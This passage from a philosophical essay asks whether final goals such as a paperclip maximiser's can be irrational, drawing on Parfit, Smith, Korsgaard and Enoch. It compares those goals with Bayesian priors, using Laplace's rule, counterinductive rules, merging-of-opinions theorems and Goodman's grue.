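Reasons for desires also leave people more freedom than reasons for beliefs do. Parfit allows that what someone has reason to want may depend on his relation to it, so a father may have more reason to want his own child to recover than to want a stranger's child to recover. People who know the same things have the same evidence that a child will recover, whatever their relation to the child. People with the same information may also reasonably devote their lives to very different things, whereas the evidence cannot support both a belief and its denial. Parfit's comparison with belief is therefore most convincing for a few things such as agony, and much less convincing for whims such as wanting parsley on the moon.

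### Whether reasons for belief face the same objections

Many philosophers doubt that there are irreducible reasons for wanting things, whatever they think about agony. J. L. Mackie argued that objective values would be utterly unlike anything else in the universe. Parfit accepts that irreducible reasons would cause nothing, which makes it hard to see how anyone could find out about them. People's convictions about what is worth wanting come from evolution and upbringing. If these would have produced the same convictions whether or not there were truths for them to match, the convictions would be right only by remarkable luck.

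Terence Cuneo, in *The Normative Web* (2007), replies that the main objections to moral facts apply equally to epistemic facts, which concern what people have reason to believe. If there are no moral facts, he argues, there are no epistemic facts. But there are epistemic facts, so there are also moral ones. To support the first step, he points out that someone who has looked at lunar rock ought to believe that the moon is made of rock, regardless of what he wants, and that nobody can observe or measure this "ought". The second step is difficult to deny, because a philosopher who says that there are no reasons to believe anything can't consistently say that people have reason to believe him. The argument extends naturally to reasons for final goals, since critics object to them on the same grounds as they object to moral facts.

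Chappell (2012), in *Knowing What Matters*, draws a similar comparison with induction. He imagines a counterinductive person who takes every past sunrise as evidence that the sun will not rise tomorrow. Nobody could argue him out of this without relying on the assumption he rejects. Yet the possibility of such a person makes very few people outside philosophy seminars less confident that the sun will rise. Chappell thinks people may likewise remain confident that pain is bad, even though they can imagine a coherent alien who thinks it good and whom they could not argue out of that view.

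Street compares this confidence to insisting, without independent evidence, that one has won the lottery. She argues that there are many coherent outlooks on what is worth wanting, so a realist who thinks his own is correct is very probably wrong. Chappell replies that each lottery ticket is equally likely to win because a chance process picks the winner. No such process picked the truth about pain, so people need not think that pain is equally likely to be good or bad. This seems right as a reply to the lottery comparison. It doesn't give anyone new evidence that pain is bad, but Chappell thinks people are in the same position with induction, where they also have to start from what seems credible to them.

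The main reply to Cuneo is that the two kinds of fact are not alike. Christopher Cowie argues in *Morality and Epistemic Judgement* (2019) that philosophers can explain epistemic norms in ways that do not work for moral norms. On one such explanation, calling lunar rock a reason to believe that the moon is made of rock only means that the rock makes this likely. Someone who doubts that there are irreducible reasons can still accept that one thing makes another likely. The reason to want to avoid agony cannot be explained this way, because it has nothing to do with likelihood. Another explanation is that true beliefs are useful, but this applies only to people who want something that the belief would help them get. A man who has no interest in the moon, and never will, still seems to be making a mistake if he thinks that it is made of cheese.

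The explanation from likelihood works well except when applied to people's starting points. If likelihood depends on each person's own prior, the counterinductive researcher with his ravens is following his evidence correctly, and so is a man whose prior leads him to conclude from lunar rock that the moon is made of cheese. A philosopher who thinks both are mistaken has to say that some coherent priors are better than others. That looks like another irreducible standard of reason, unless he can explain it further. Cowie's kind of reply is therefore weakest for priors, the beliefs that most resemble final goals. A philosopher can avoid the difficulty by accepting that all coherent priors are equally reasonable, but then he can no longer say that it is always irrational to examine lunar rock and still believe the moon is made of cheese.

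If the comparison with belief succeeds, it removes a general objection to reasons for final goals, but it does not show which final goals people have reason to adopt or avoid. Someone could accept that there are irreducible reasons for belief but think there are none for wanting one thing over another. To convince this person, Parfit would have to return to the case of agony.

### What "irrational" adds to "bad"

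If Parfit is right that other people's suffering gives everyone a reason to care, then the paperclip maximiser is mistaken about what to want, even if a careful examination of its reasoning found no error. Chappell thinks such agents are possible. An alien who believes that pain is good could draw every conclusion correctly and resolve every inconsistency in its views. Its outlook would have no structural flaw, because the correct outlook would have the same structure with different content.

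Chappell concludes that such an agent can be procedurally faultless but substantively irrational. Procedural rationality, which is close to structural rationality, means reasoning well from whatever starting points one has. Substantive rationality also requires the right starting points, which include trusting induction, taking the badness of pain for granted and wanting things that are worth wanting. Chappell admits that there is no neutral test for whether starting points are right. A critic of the paperclip maximiser therefore can't expect to find a premise that the machine accepts and that implies its goal is a mistake, and the same problem arises in arguing with someone who distrusts induction.

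Calling the machine's goal bad is different from calling the machine irrational. In the ordinary sense, a goal is bad if it would be bad for someone to achieve it, and a Humean can say this about turning cities into paperclips. To call an agent irrational, in the substantive sense, is to criticize it for failing to respond to reasons that it has. A person can deserve either criticism without the other. The man with future-Tuesday indifference harms only himself, so his attitude is irrational but not wicked. Someone who has made a reasonable mistake about what is worth wanting might have a terrible goal without being irrational.

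Parfit's followers can therefore say that the maximiser has a reason to stop, whatever it wants, and that it is failing to respond to facts about suffering that it knows. This goes further than saying that the world would be worse if it succeeded. Williams would dismiss the claim that the machine has such a reason as bluff.

None of this implies that the machine will make mistakes about steel or lose interest in paperclips. Chappell stresses that for Parfit the truths about reasons exert no force on anyone, so a person can know what he has reason to care about and still not care. (Whether a superintelligence would discover these truths is a further question.) Parfit also thinks it makes little difference if a Humean refuses to use the word "irrational", provided the Humean agrees that some desires give people no good reason to act, which most Humeans do not.

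## The view that coherence alone rules out strange goals

Chappell's alien, who thinks pain is good, has no structural flaw. Some philosophers doubt that anyone with such an outlook could be fully coherent. They argue that coherence, or just being an agent, requires much more than taking the means to one's ends and having preferences that are consistent by decision theorists' standards. Unlike Parfit, they do not appeal to independent facts about what people have reason to want. If they are right, a critic can argue against the paperclip maximiser from its own commitments.

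### Being equally real at all times

In *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970), Nagel begins with prudence, people's ordinary concern for their own futures. *Nagel's Internalism* discusses his example of someone who will holiday in Italy. Once he is there, he will have a reason to speak Italian. Most people would say that he therefore has a reason to learn it now, even if he doesn't yet care whether he will be able to speak it there.

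A Humean can agree only if learning Italian would serve some desire the man has now. If each reason applies only while the person has the desire behind it, the man could know that he will have a reason to speak Italian in July, and that he must start in May to manage it, yet have no reason in May to open a grammar book. Nagel thinks instead that reasons are timeless, so a person who will have a reason to do something has a reason now to help make it possible.

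He bases this on how people think of themselves. A person sees himself as lasting through time, and the present as no more real than any other time. So in May he should be able to make the same judgement about July that he will make in July, apart from the tense. When he judges in July that he has a reason to speak Italian, he will accept a justification for doing something about it. If his judgement in May carries no such justification, it is a different judgement, and he is thinking of himself in July as if he were somebody else.

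This seems to describe the man with future-Tuesday indifference well. He knows on Monday that on Tuesday he will treat his agony as a reason to make it stop. If he gives that reason no weight on Monday, he is not treating the sufferer as himself. Sobel's principle that future reasons transfer to the present leads to the same conclusion, but Nagel tries to derive such a principle from something the man already believes about himself.

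Shemmer (2020), in *Subjectivism about Future Reasons or The Guise of Caring*, denies that any argument of this form is valid. He will have a birthday in ten years, but he has no reason to celebrate it today. He also imagines that he will one day lose all his intellectual interests and devote his life to getting rich. He doesn't think such a life would be illegitimate, but it doesn't attract him, and he doubts that he must start working towards it now.

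The birthday poses little problem, since a reason to celebrate in ten years could still be a reason today not to prevent the party. The case of the future money-maker is harder, because it is unclear why a person should serve values he does not share just because he will later hold them. But the man with future-Tuesday indifference differs from the money-maker because he already cares about pain on every other day. He seems to be making a mistake even if people may sometimes ignore what they will later want.

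People's attitudes to the past also suggest that a person can see all times as equally real without caring about them equally. Dougherty (2015), in *Future-Bias and Practical Reason*, discusses a case of Parfit's in which a patient wakes up in hospital with amnesia and doesn't know whether she had a four-hour operation yesterday or will have a one-hour operation tomorrow. Most people would rather have had the longer operation. Dougherty argues that this bias is irrational, because it leads people to change their minds for no good reason. He imagines a volunteer, Victoria, to whom five hours of past pain matter only as much as one hour of future pain. She decides that five unpleasant hours of clearing rubbish from a riverbank would be her fair share. Once those hours are in the past, they seem a much smaller sacrifice, so she feels she has more to do.

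Victoria's reasoning does look silly, though Dougherty accepts that someone could reasonably be more confident that the bias is permissible than that any argument against it is sound. Nagel does not need to condemn the bias, since nobody can act on a reason to prevent yesterday's pain. But if the patient is permitted to care less about a pain because it is over, the fact that she was equally real when she felt it does not determine how much it should matter to her.

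The paperclip maximiser is prudent, since it cares as much about paperclips in a thousand years as about paperclips today. Nagel offered a parallel argument about other people, that someone who sees himself as one person among others, all equally real, must regard his own reasons as reasons for everyone. He later gave up the view that all reasons are of this kind. Even if that view were right, it wouldn't rule out the maximiser's goal, because the argument works by extending to others what a person already accepts in his own case. Someone who takes his own pain as a reason to act would have to take other people's pain as a reason too, but the maximiser doesn't take even its own pain, if it has any, as a reason. It can agree that its reasons are reasons for everyone and conclude that everyone ought to make paperclips.

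### Whether rational people would want the same things

Smith (2024), in *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, revisits a bolder claim from his earlier book *The Moral Problem* (1994). There he argued that something is desirable for its own sake only if everyone would want it once their beliefs and desires were immune to reasoned criticism. This requires people to know how to achieve their ends and to have suitably general desires that form a coherent, unified set. He realised that people could apparently meet all these conditions and still want very different things. Truth prevents such arbitrariness in beliefs, but desires are neither true nor false, so he added the requirement that everyone's desires converge.

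The requirement covers every possible rational being. Even if all existing people wanted only pleasure, their agreement would be an accident, and other possible beings might agree on something else. Smith therefore had to explain why fully rational beings must agree. He expected them to argue as moral philosophers do, adjusting their principles and judgements about cases until the two fit together. Their beliefs about what is desirable would gradually converge, and their desires would follow, since it is incoherent to judge something desirable and not want it.

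Smith now says this defence fails. He imagines two excellent philosophers, Shinger and Shcanlon, who each consider the other's premises carefully and find satisfactory grounds for rejecting them. Shinger ends up a utilitarian and Shcanlon a contractualist, who holds that morality depends on principles people could agree on. A critic would already have to know what is desirable to say which of them started from better premises, but their agreement was supposed to establish what is desirable. A paperclip maximiser could take part in the same discussion, revise its views just as conscientiously and still keep its goal.

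### A coherence requirement on desires

Smith, in *Parfit's Mistaken Metaethics*, answers the agony argument with a more specific proposal. He starts from the idea that a rational agent has the capacities to believe things for reasons and to realise its desires. These can interfere with each other. In wishful thinking, for example, a person's desires lead him to ignore his evidence. Smith suggests that the two capacities can fit together fully only in someone who has two dominant desires, each held for its own sake. The first is not to interfere with anyone's use of the capacities, including one's own, now or in the future. The second is to do what one can to ensure that oneself and others have these capacities to use.

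Agony makes it impossible to think or act properly, and Smith suggests that this may be what distinguishes it from mere pain. So anyone who was fully informed and coherent would want to avoid future agony so that they could keep thinking and acting properly. On his view, anything we would want if we were fully informed and rational is desirable, so avoiding agony is desirable for everyone, including people who do not care about it now. Parfit assumed that a desire-based theory could not reach this conclusion because it contains no basic claims about what people should want. Smith replies that such a claim follows from the theory's account of coherence.

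If this works, it also makes reasons for desire much more like reasons for belief. Smith borrows from Judith Jarvis Thomson's *Normativity* (2008) the idea that a belief is correct if it is true, trust is correct if the person is trustworthy, and a desire is correct if its object is desirable. On this view, a reason for any of these attitudes is evidence that it is correct. Cowie's explanation of reasons for belief in terms of likelihood would then extend to desires, since what agony does to people is evidence that avoiding it is desirable.

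Smith's requirement differs from the usual coherence requirements on belief because it specifies what people should want. Someone whose credences in rain and in no rain add up to more than 1 can fix this by lowering either, and the coherence requirement doesn't specify how likely rain is. Smith's requirement also addresses a conflict that might never occur, since a person can want many things without ever being tempted into wishful thinking. A closer parallel would be a rule that everyone must trust induction because this keeps the rest of their beliefs in order. But the counterinductive researcher has coherent credences without trusting induction, so most philosophers would regard such a rule as a demand for a better starting point.

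The part about other people is even harder to match with a parallel in belief. A person's beliefs do not become incoherent because a neighbour reasons badly. A man can form accurate beliefs and achieve everything he wants while keeping his neighbour locked in a cellar. This is dreadful, but his own capacities are not obviously in conflict.

The man with future-Tuesday indifference violates the requirement if Tuesday's operation is agonising, and he would still violate it if he became more consistent by ceasing to care about agony on any day. But suppose he accepts six hours of toothache next Tuesday to avoid a minute of it on Wednesday, and the toothache would leave him able to think and act. He seems just as odd, yet he doesn't violate the new requirement. Smith could fall back on his older demand that desires be general and unified, which an exception for Tuesdays violates. He still thinks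 this demand applies to some desires. Parfit would object, as he does to Markovits, that coherence is the wrong explanation.

The paperclip maximiser fails more clearly. It would switch itself off for good if someone offered to make a billion paperclips in return and it expected to make fewer by staying on. It would also build factories over people who were pursuing their own plans. On Smith's view, its mistake is to care about paperclips more than about anyone's ability to think and act. A machine that kept out of people's way, helped them when it could and made paperclips the rest of the time might be fully rational. His view therefore allows harmless whims, as Parfit does with parsley on the moon.

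The maximiser can reply that its capacities do not conflict. It wants paperclips to exist, not to believe that they exist, so it has every reason to keep its beliefs about them accurate. It protects its own abilities for as long as they are useful, and other people's abilities are no part of its psychology. Smith can draw an answer from his recent work, where he compares agents with parasites. Some parasites are better than others at living off a host, and this standard comes from what a parasite is. He thinks the best agents reliably do what they have most reason to do, and would still do it if their circumstances were somewhat different.

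A perfectly coherent Humean agent is fragile by this standard. He may later want different things and undo what he is working for now, a problem that Smith credits Nagel with noticing. Other people may stop him, unless they want compatible things, are weaker than he is or live too far away. Smith thinks ideal agents would be more secure if lacking the desire to help others, or the desire to leave them alone, were open to reasoned criticism. An agent who lost one of these desires could then recognise the fault and use self-control to act well anyway. Smith therefore prefers a theory of reasons on which lacking either desire is a fault. On that theory, ideal agents would all have these two desires but could otherwise want whatever they liked.

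Smith postpones the argument that no rival account of ideal agents does better than his. The comparison he does make also has a gap. The maximiser's wish not to interfere with people would protect them, but it would not protect the maximiser. The maximiser has an interest in people having such a wish, but it can admit this without sharing the wish, just as the best parasite does not have to care how other parasites are doing. Smith can reply that he is comparing whole theories, and that his would make every ideal agent more secure if it were true. But that seems a poor ground for believing a theory of reasons.

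### From valuing anything to valuing rational agency

Korsgaard's attempt to derive limits on goals, in *The Sources of Normativity* (1996), starts from what happens when a person asks whether to act on a desire. The argument has five steps:

1. People are aware of their impulses and can ask whether to act on them, so they need reasons in order to act.
2. What counts as a reason for a person depends on how she thinks of herself, for example as a mother or a doctor. Korsgaard calls this a practical identity.
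3. She could give up any one of these identities, but without some such identity she would have no reasons at all. Her need for one comes from her humanity, by which Korsgaard means her nature as a reflective being who needs reasons.
4. Her humanity is therefore the source of all her reasons, so if she values anything, she must value her humanity.
5. Other people's humanity is the same as hers, so she must value that too.

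In a passage that Philosophy News quotes, Korsgaard states the fourth step as "you must value your own humanity if you are to act at all". Ridge's *Why Must We Treat Humanity with Respect?* examines a related version of the argument, in which Korsgaard traces the conditions of the goodness of the things people choose back to the power of rational choice, which she says must itself be unconditionally valuable.

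Critics most often deny the fourth step. Something can be the source of a thing's value without being valuable itself, as illness is the source of medicine's value. Korsgaard has since explained that she does not mean to infer the value of humanity from its being a source. She thinks that a person who pursues what is good for her as though it really mattered is already treating herself as someone who matters. This is plausible for a person who takes a holiday because she needs one, but much less so for the maximiser, which wants paperclips for reasons other than its own good. If it asked itself why it should make them, its answer would be about the paperclips, not its own power to choose. It may never ask, in which case the argument does not get past the first step.

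The fifth step is also open to doubt. Baehr (2003), in *Korsgaard on the Foundations of Moral Obligation*, argues that the sense in which people must value their own humanity is too weak to support moral obligation. A ruthless businesswoman may value her capacity for choice because all her projects depend on it. She can agree that her rivals must value theirs for the same reason, and still care nothing for them. Korsgaard also argues that reasons cannot be private in this way, but that argument too has drawn much criticism.

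### Agents and shmagents

In *Agency, shmagency*, Enoch (2006) asks why anyone should care about being an agent, even if Korsgaard or Smith is right about what that involves. He imagines a sceptic who accepts the argument but is happy to be a shmagent, which is much like an agent but lacks the aim that agents are supposed to have. Similarly, someone who doesn't try to avoid checkmate isn't really playing chess, but that gives him no reason to try unless he has a reason to play. In *Shmagency Revisited*, Enoch argues that norms built into agency could be just as arbitrary as the desires people happen to have. A paperclip maximiser could likewise accept Smith's account of ideal agents and conclude only that it isn't one.

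Some defenders reply that agency, unlike chess, is not optional. A chess player can stop playing and consider whether to start again, but a sceptic who asks for a reason to be an agent is already weighing reasons, which is what agents do. Enoch answers that being unable to avoid something does not show that one should do it. A prisoner forced to play chess for the rest of his life may still have no reason to try to win.

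A better reply is that we don't need to give the sceptic the answer he demands. Paakkunainen (2018), in *Doing Away with the "Shmagency" Objection to Constitutivism*, argues that the nature of agency could give agents genuine reasons even if they had no further reason to be agents. Similarly, a mother has reasons to feed her child whether or not she had any reason to become a mother. Silverstein, in *The Shmagency Question* (2015), also thinks that philosophers have overestimated the objection. He argues that it makes sense to ask what one's reasons are only from an agent's point of view, so once the norms of agency settle what those reasons are, there is no further question about reasons. He doesn't base the authority of these norms on the fact that nobody can escape them.

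These replies seem to answer the bare demand for a reason to be an agent, but they do not show that a norm against turning cities into paperclips is part of agency. Critics have developed the objection by imagining shmagents who are intelligent and well informed, who deliberate and give what look like reasons for what they do, but who lack whatever aim the theory says all agents share. The paperclip maximiser is an example. If everything that forms plans and pursues goals is an agent, the machine is one, but it is hard to see how being an agent in this thin sense could require more than competence in choosing means. If being an agent also involves valuing humanity or wanting to leave others alone, the machine may not be an agent, and then the norms of agency do not apply to it. A defender can accept this and say that the theory is only about beings like us. That might explain why a human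 being would be irrational to live for paperclips, but it would not show that the machine is irrational.

A similar question about belief is easier to answer. Suppose a man says that the moon is made of cheese, even after handling lunar rock and admitting that it is strong evidence against his view, and doesn't mind being called a "shmeliever" instead of a believer. Most people would begin to doubt that he really believed it, because a belief is supposed to respond to what one takes to be evidence. Nobody would have the same doubt about whether the maximiser really wants paperclips, since it plans for them, gives up other things for them and would be very hard to stop.

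## The view that starting beliefs are as free as final goals

Unlike the "shmeliever", a man whose prior makes him treat lunar rock as evidence that the moon is made of cheese clearly does believe it. Suppose he starts with a credence of 0.9 that the moon is cheese. He suspects that old cheese turns to stone in a vacuum, so he thinks astronauts would bring back something like rock with probability 0.8 if the moon is cheese, and only 0.4 if it isn't. When they return with rock, he multiplies 0.9 by 0.8 to get 0.72 for cheese, and 0.1 by 0.4 to get 0.04 against. He then scales these to add to 1, which gives him a credence of about 0.95 in cheese.

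Subjective Bayesians hold that the man with the cheese prior has reasoned perfectly well, because his prior is coherent and he has updated it by the usual Bayesian rule. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they disagree about what coherence involves, and some think that nobody should start out completely certain about anything that could have been otherwise. The man meets this condition too.

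Colin Howson compares this view to deductive logic, which determines what follows from a set of premises but not which consistent premises people should start with. Hume's followers think of decision theory and final goals in much the same way. Someone who accepts both views will say that people can use reason to work out the consequences of their starting beliefs and final goals, but not to judge those beliefs and goals themselves.

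This is less shocking than it sounds, because hardly anyone has a prior like the one about cheese. An adult who says that the moon is made of cheese probably trusts photographs, geologists and his own eyes on every other subject, so he breaks his own rules when he distrusts them about the moon. A subjective Bayesian can call him irrational for that. A Humean can similarly criticise a man who claims to live for paperclips but also wants company and rest. The dispute is about someone whose beliefs are odd from the start.

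### Ten sunrises

The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed a rule for predicting whether something will happen again. If it has happened *s* times in *n* trials, the credence that it will happen next time should be (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2). Someone who follows this rule and has seen the sun rise on each of ten days has a credence of 11/12 that it will rise tomorrow. A counterinductive person could follow the reversed rule, (*f* + 1)/(*n* + 2), where *f* is the number of failures. After the same ten sunrises, his credence that the sun will rise tomorrow is 1/12.

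Both rules are coherent. Whatever has happened so far, each assigns a credence between 0 and 1 to a sunrise on the next day, and the rest to no sunrise. Multiplying these credences day by day gives a probability for every possible sequence of days, and the probabilities of all sequences of a given length sum to 1. The counterinductive person also updates correctly, because he has followed the prior he began with, on which sunrises and failures tend to balance out.

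The order of successes and failures affects a sequence's probability under the reversed rule but not under Laplace's. Under Laplace's rule, success-success-failure has a probability of 1/2 × 2/3 × 1/4, or 1/12, and so do success-failure-success and failure-success-success. Under the reversed rule, success-success-failure has a probability of 1/2 × 1/3 × 3/4, or 1/8, while success-failure-success has a probability of 1/2 × 2/3 × 1/2, or 1/6. A prior is *exchangeable* if the probability of a sequence depends only on how many successes it contains, so Laplace's prior is exchangeable but the reversed one isn't.

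Bruno de Finetti proved that if someone has an exchangeable prior over an endless series of days, meaning that the order of outcomes doesn't affect their probability, he must treat the days like tosses of a coin whose bias he may not know. For him, an unbroken run of sunrises can never make the next one less likely. The series has to be endless, because someone who deals red card after red card from a single pack is right to expect black, even though his prior is exchangeable too. Exchangeability doesn't guarantee learning, though. If he is certain from the start that the coin is fair, his credence in the next sunrise will stay at 1/2 for ever. So induction needs an assumption that the days are alike and some openness about what they are like, and coherence doesn't require either.

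The case against future-Tuesday indifference relies on a similar assumption. If a person is neutral between days, exchanging a pain on Tuesday for an equal pain on Wednesday makes his week neither better nor worse, just as swapping what happens on those days makes the sequence neither more nor less likely if his prior is exchangeable. Both assumptions have sensible exceptions. Rain tends to come in spells, so the order of wet and dry days matters to a forecaster, and some people would like the best part of their lives to come last. But most people would want a reason for treating the days differently in each case. A philosopher who thinks it unreasonable to make different predictions about different days without such a reason will find it hard to say why it is acceptable to care about them differently without one.

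The comparison does not apply to the paperclip maximiser, which is already neutral between days. It also does not settle whether reason requires either assumption. A subjective Bayesian can have an exchangeable prior about sunrises and say that other people need not share it.

### Whether shared evidence brings people together

Critics of subjective Bayesianism usually complain that it permits almost anything. Its defenders reply that the freedom is temporary, because people who start with different priors will come to agree as they see more of the same evidence. According to *Standards for Modest Bayesian Credences*, the statistician Leonard Savage understood scientific objectivity as agreement that arises from shared evidence.

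David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved the best-known theorem of this kind in 1962. Suppose two people have priors about an endless series of observations and agree about which events have probability zero. Each must then be certain that their credences about the future will merge as they watch the series together, meaning that the largest difference between their credences in any future event, however complicated, will shrink towards zero. QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions* gives a one-way version. If the second person gives probability zero to every event that the first does, and perhaps to others, only the second has to be certain that their credences will merge.

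A pessimist might use (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 10), as if he had seen eight more failures than Laplace's follower. His prior is exchangeable, and the two agree about which events have probability zero. The table compares their credences with those of the counterinductive person as the sun keeps rising.

| Sunrises seen, with no failures | Laplace's rule | The pessimist | The reversed rule |
|---|---|---|---|
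| 0 | 0.500 | 0.100 | 0.500 |
| 10 | 0.917 | 0.550 | 0.083 |
| 1,000 | 0.999 | 0.991 | 0.001 |

The pessimist eventually changes their mind, but the counterinductive person starts in complete agreement with Laplace's follower about tomorrow and ends up almost certain of the opposite. The theorem does not apply to these two because they disagree about which events have probability zero. The reversed rule gives a higher probability to whichever outcome has happened less often so far, so someone who follows it must be certain that the proportion of sunrises will settle at exactly 1/2 in the long run. Laplace's rule spreads credence evenly over all proportions from 0 to 1, so it gives probability zero to any exact value, including 1/2.

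The counterinductive person gives every finite run of days a probability above zero, even ten sunrises in a row, which he puts at about one in forty million. He does rule out any long-run proportion of sunrises other than 1/2, but no finite number of sunrises contradicts that belief.

A little doubt about his rule would be enough to correct him. Suppose his prior mixes the reversed rule with Laplace's, at odds of 999 to 1 in favour of the reversed rule. Laplace's rule gives ten sunrises in a row a probability of 1/11, which is more than three and a half million times the probability under the reversed rule. After ten sunrises, the odds are therefore more than 3,600 to 1 in favour of Laplace's rule, and his credence in another sunrise is about 0.92. He can keep his opinion through many sunrises only if he starts with almost no doubt about his rule.

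The theorem's critics think it assumes too much. Miller and Sanchirico, in *Genericity of Nowhere Weak Merging*, say that assuming the priors are compatible in this way is the same as assuming that they merge. Nielsen and Stewart, in *Persistent Disagreement and Polarization in a Bayesian Setting*, call the assumption "heavy-handed" and replace it with a weaker one. They prove that a person must then be certain only that the two opinions will either merge or polarise. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, the long run may also be too long to be useful, and the theorem shows only what each person must be certain will happen, which may not happen.

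Nielsen and Stewart also show that shared evidence can increase disagreement between two people even when neither has a strange prior. In their example, two polling experts have credences of 5/12 and 7/12 that a party will win an election, and then both learn which candidates have won the primaries. The first expert had thought the party's nominee was the weakest candidate in the race, and the second had thought she was the strongest. Their credences move to 1/3 and 2/3. Neither has made a mistake, so continued disagreement after seeing the same evidence does not by itself show that someone is irrational.

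Even with these limits on convergence, people who are open to each other's hypotheses can expect evidence to settle many of their differences in belief. But two machines can agree about every fact and still have different final goals. A machine that values paperclips and happiness equally can learn everything about both and still value them equally, because no observation counts as a success for one goal and a failure for the other. So the parallel between priors and final goals is closest for priors that leave almost no room for doubt, like the unblended reversed rule, because the starting beliefs of more open-minded people matter less and less as evidence comes in.

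### Accuracy

Subjective Bayesians also need to explain why credences should be coherent. One traditional argument is that incoherent credences can lead a person to accept bets that guarantee him a loss. As the Stanford Encyclopedia observes, this seems to give him only a practical reason to avoid incoherent credences. James Joyce (1998) offered a different argument, which depends only on the aim of having accurate credences.

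Suppose someone has a credence of 0.6 that it will rain tomorrow and 0.6 that it will not. His inaccuracy on the Brier measure is the sum of the squared distances between each credence and the truth, which counts as 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one. A lower score is better. Whether or not it rains, he is off by 0.4 on one claim and 0.6 on the other, so he scores 0.16 + 0.36 = 0.52. If he had given each claim a credence of 0.5, he would have scored 0.50 in either case. He can work this out without any evidence about the weather. Joyce showed that for every incoherent set of credences, some alternative is certain to be more accurate. On the Brier measure, no coherent set has this defect.

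This seems to be a good argument against incoherence, but it doesn't rule out the reversed rule. After ten sunrises, the counterinductive person has a credence of 1/12 that the sun will rise again and 11/12 that it won't. If it rises, he scores about 1.68 and Laplace's follower scores about 0.01. If it doesn't, they swap scores. Neither set of credences is certain to be more accurate than the other. The counterinductive person can even use the Brier measure to defend himself, because he expects to score about 0.15 with his own credences and about 1.54 with Laplace's. He cares about accuracy as much as anyone does and thinks the reversed rule is the way to achieve it, and the man with the cheese prior can defend his own credences in the same way.

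Richard Pettigrew has tried to derive more constraints on belief from accuracy by asking how much inaccuracy a person should risk before he has any evidence. Someone who wants to minimize his worst possible score will give rain and no rain a credence of 0.5 each, since any other coherent pair would score worse than 0.50 in one kind of weather. But this caution is an attitude beyond wanting accuracy, and a bolder person might risk a bad score for the chance of a good one. Awkwardly, a cautious person predicting sunrises should also give every possible sequence of days the same credence to minimize his worst score, which leaves him with a credence of 1/2 in the next sunrise however many he has seen.

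### Evenness and simplicity

Objective Bayesians think that a reasonable prior must be unbiased as well as coherent. Many accept a *principle of indifference*, according to which a person should have equal credence in two claims if his evidence supports neither more than the other. If someone knows nothing about a die except that it has six similar faces, he should have a credence of 1/6 that it will land on six. A subjective Bayesian would say that he may have this credence but doesn't have to.

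It is hard to decide what to be indifferent between. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of a square whose sides are between 1 and 4 centimetres long. If a person spreads his credence evenly over the possible lengths, his credence that the sides are shorter than 2 centimetres will be 1/3. But if he spreads it evenly over the possible areas, which run from 1 to 16 square centimetres, his credence that the area is less than 4 square centimetres will be only 1/5, though this is the same claim. Harold Jeffreys and E. T. Jaynes looked for a prior that does not depend on the choice of scale. Their method gives 1/2, because it treats a doubling from 1 to 2 centimetres like a doubling from 2 to 4. Roger White suggests that the principle may not be at fault. On his view, someone who thinks his evidence is evenly balanced over both lengths and areas must be wrong about at least one of them.

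The same difficulty arises with sunrises. Someone who gives equal credence to every possible sequence of days with and without a sunrise will never learn from experience. Someone who instead divides his credence equally among the possible total numbers of sunrises, and then divides each total's share equally among the orders in which it could occur, will follow Laplace's rule. Over eleven days there are twelve possible totals, so he gives eleven sunrises a credence of 1/12. If there are ten sunrises, the one failure could fall on any of the eleven days, so he gives ten sunrises followed by a failure a credence of 1/12 × 1/11, or 1/132. Eleven sunrises are therefore eleven times as likely as ten and then a failure, and after ten sunrises his credence in another is 11/12. Both people spread their credences evenly, so evenness alone doesn't favour the one who learns.

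Another proposal is to favour simple hypotheses. In Ray Solomonoff's version, a hypothesis loses half its starting weight for every extra binary digit in the shortest computer program that expresses it. Nobody with this prior could begin, like the counterinductive person, almost certain of the reversed rule. Laplace's rule and the reversed rule both have short programs, so both begin with a reasonable weight, and ten sunrises are enough to favour Laplace's.

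How simple a hypothesis is depends on the language used to state it. The philosopher Nelson Goodman illustrated this with an invented word, *grue*. An object is grue if it is green and first examined before a certain time, or if it is blue and not examined before then. Suppose that time is midnight tonight, and a jeweller has examined ten emeralds, all green and therefore all grue. She will examine another emerald tomorrow. If she applies Laplace's rule to green, her credence is 11/12 that it will be green. If she applies the rule to grue, her credence is 11/12 that it will be grue, and therefore blue.

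Whether "grue" is a more complicated word than "green" depends on the language you start with. Our definition of "grue" mentions a date, but someone brought up to speak of *grue* and *bleen* (defined the same way with the colours swapped) would have to mention a date to define "green". In his language, "All emeralds are grue" is the simpler hypothesis. Changing the programming language can alter the weights in Solomonoff's prior by only a limited factor, so enough evidence will eventually overcome the difference, but that factor can be as large as one likes if the language is strange enough. Exchangeability depends on vocabulary too. If the order of green and blue emeralds doesn't matter under a prior, the order of grue and bleen emeralds usually will.

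The man with future-Tuesday indifference can use the same trick. Let *dolour* mean pain on any day except Tuesday. He can then say that he cares about dolour equally whenever it comes, and ask why other people add a special concern for Tuesdays. An objective Bayesian will want to answer that green things really resemble one another in a way that grue things do not. A critic of the man can likewise answer that an agony on Tuesday really is like an agony on Wednesday. Both answers seem right, but they go beyond coherence, because they assume that some resemblances ought to guide people. Someone who relies on that assumption about emeralds can no longer object to such standards for goals just because they are substantive, though he can still ask which resemblances matter to what people should want. If real resemblance is the only test, the paperclip maximiser's goal passes, because paperclips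 resemble one another very closely.

A subjective Bayesian can accept all this about green and grue as a description of how people think. He expects the next emerald to be green and would advise his friends to expect the same. He denies only that someone with different starting beliefs has broken a rule of reason.

### Reasons that depend on the believer

Most subjective Bayesians defend their view as an account of credences and say nothing about goals. Sharon Street, who also denies that the man with future-Tuesday indifference is irrational, defends a view that covers both. In *Evolution and the Normativity of Epistemic Reasons*, Street (2009) compares the fact that someone is suffering, which seems to be a reason to help, with the fact that every tiger so far has eaten meat, which seems to be a reason to believe that the next one will. She holds that both facts are reasons only because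 people treat them as reasons.

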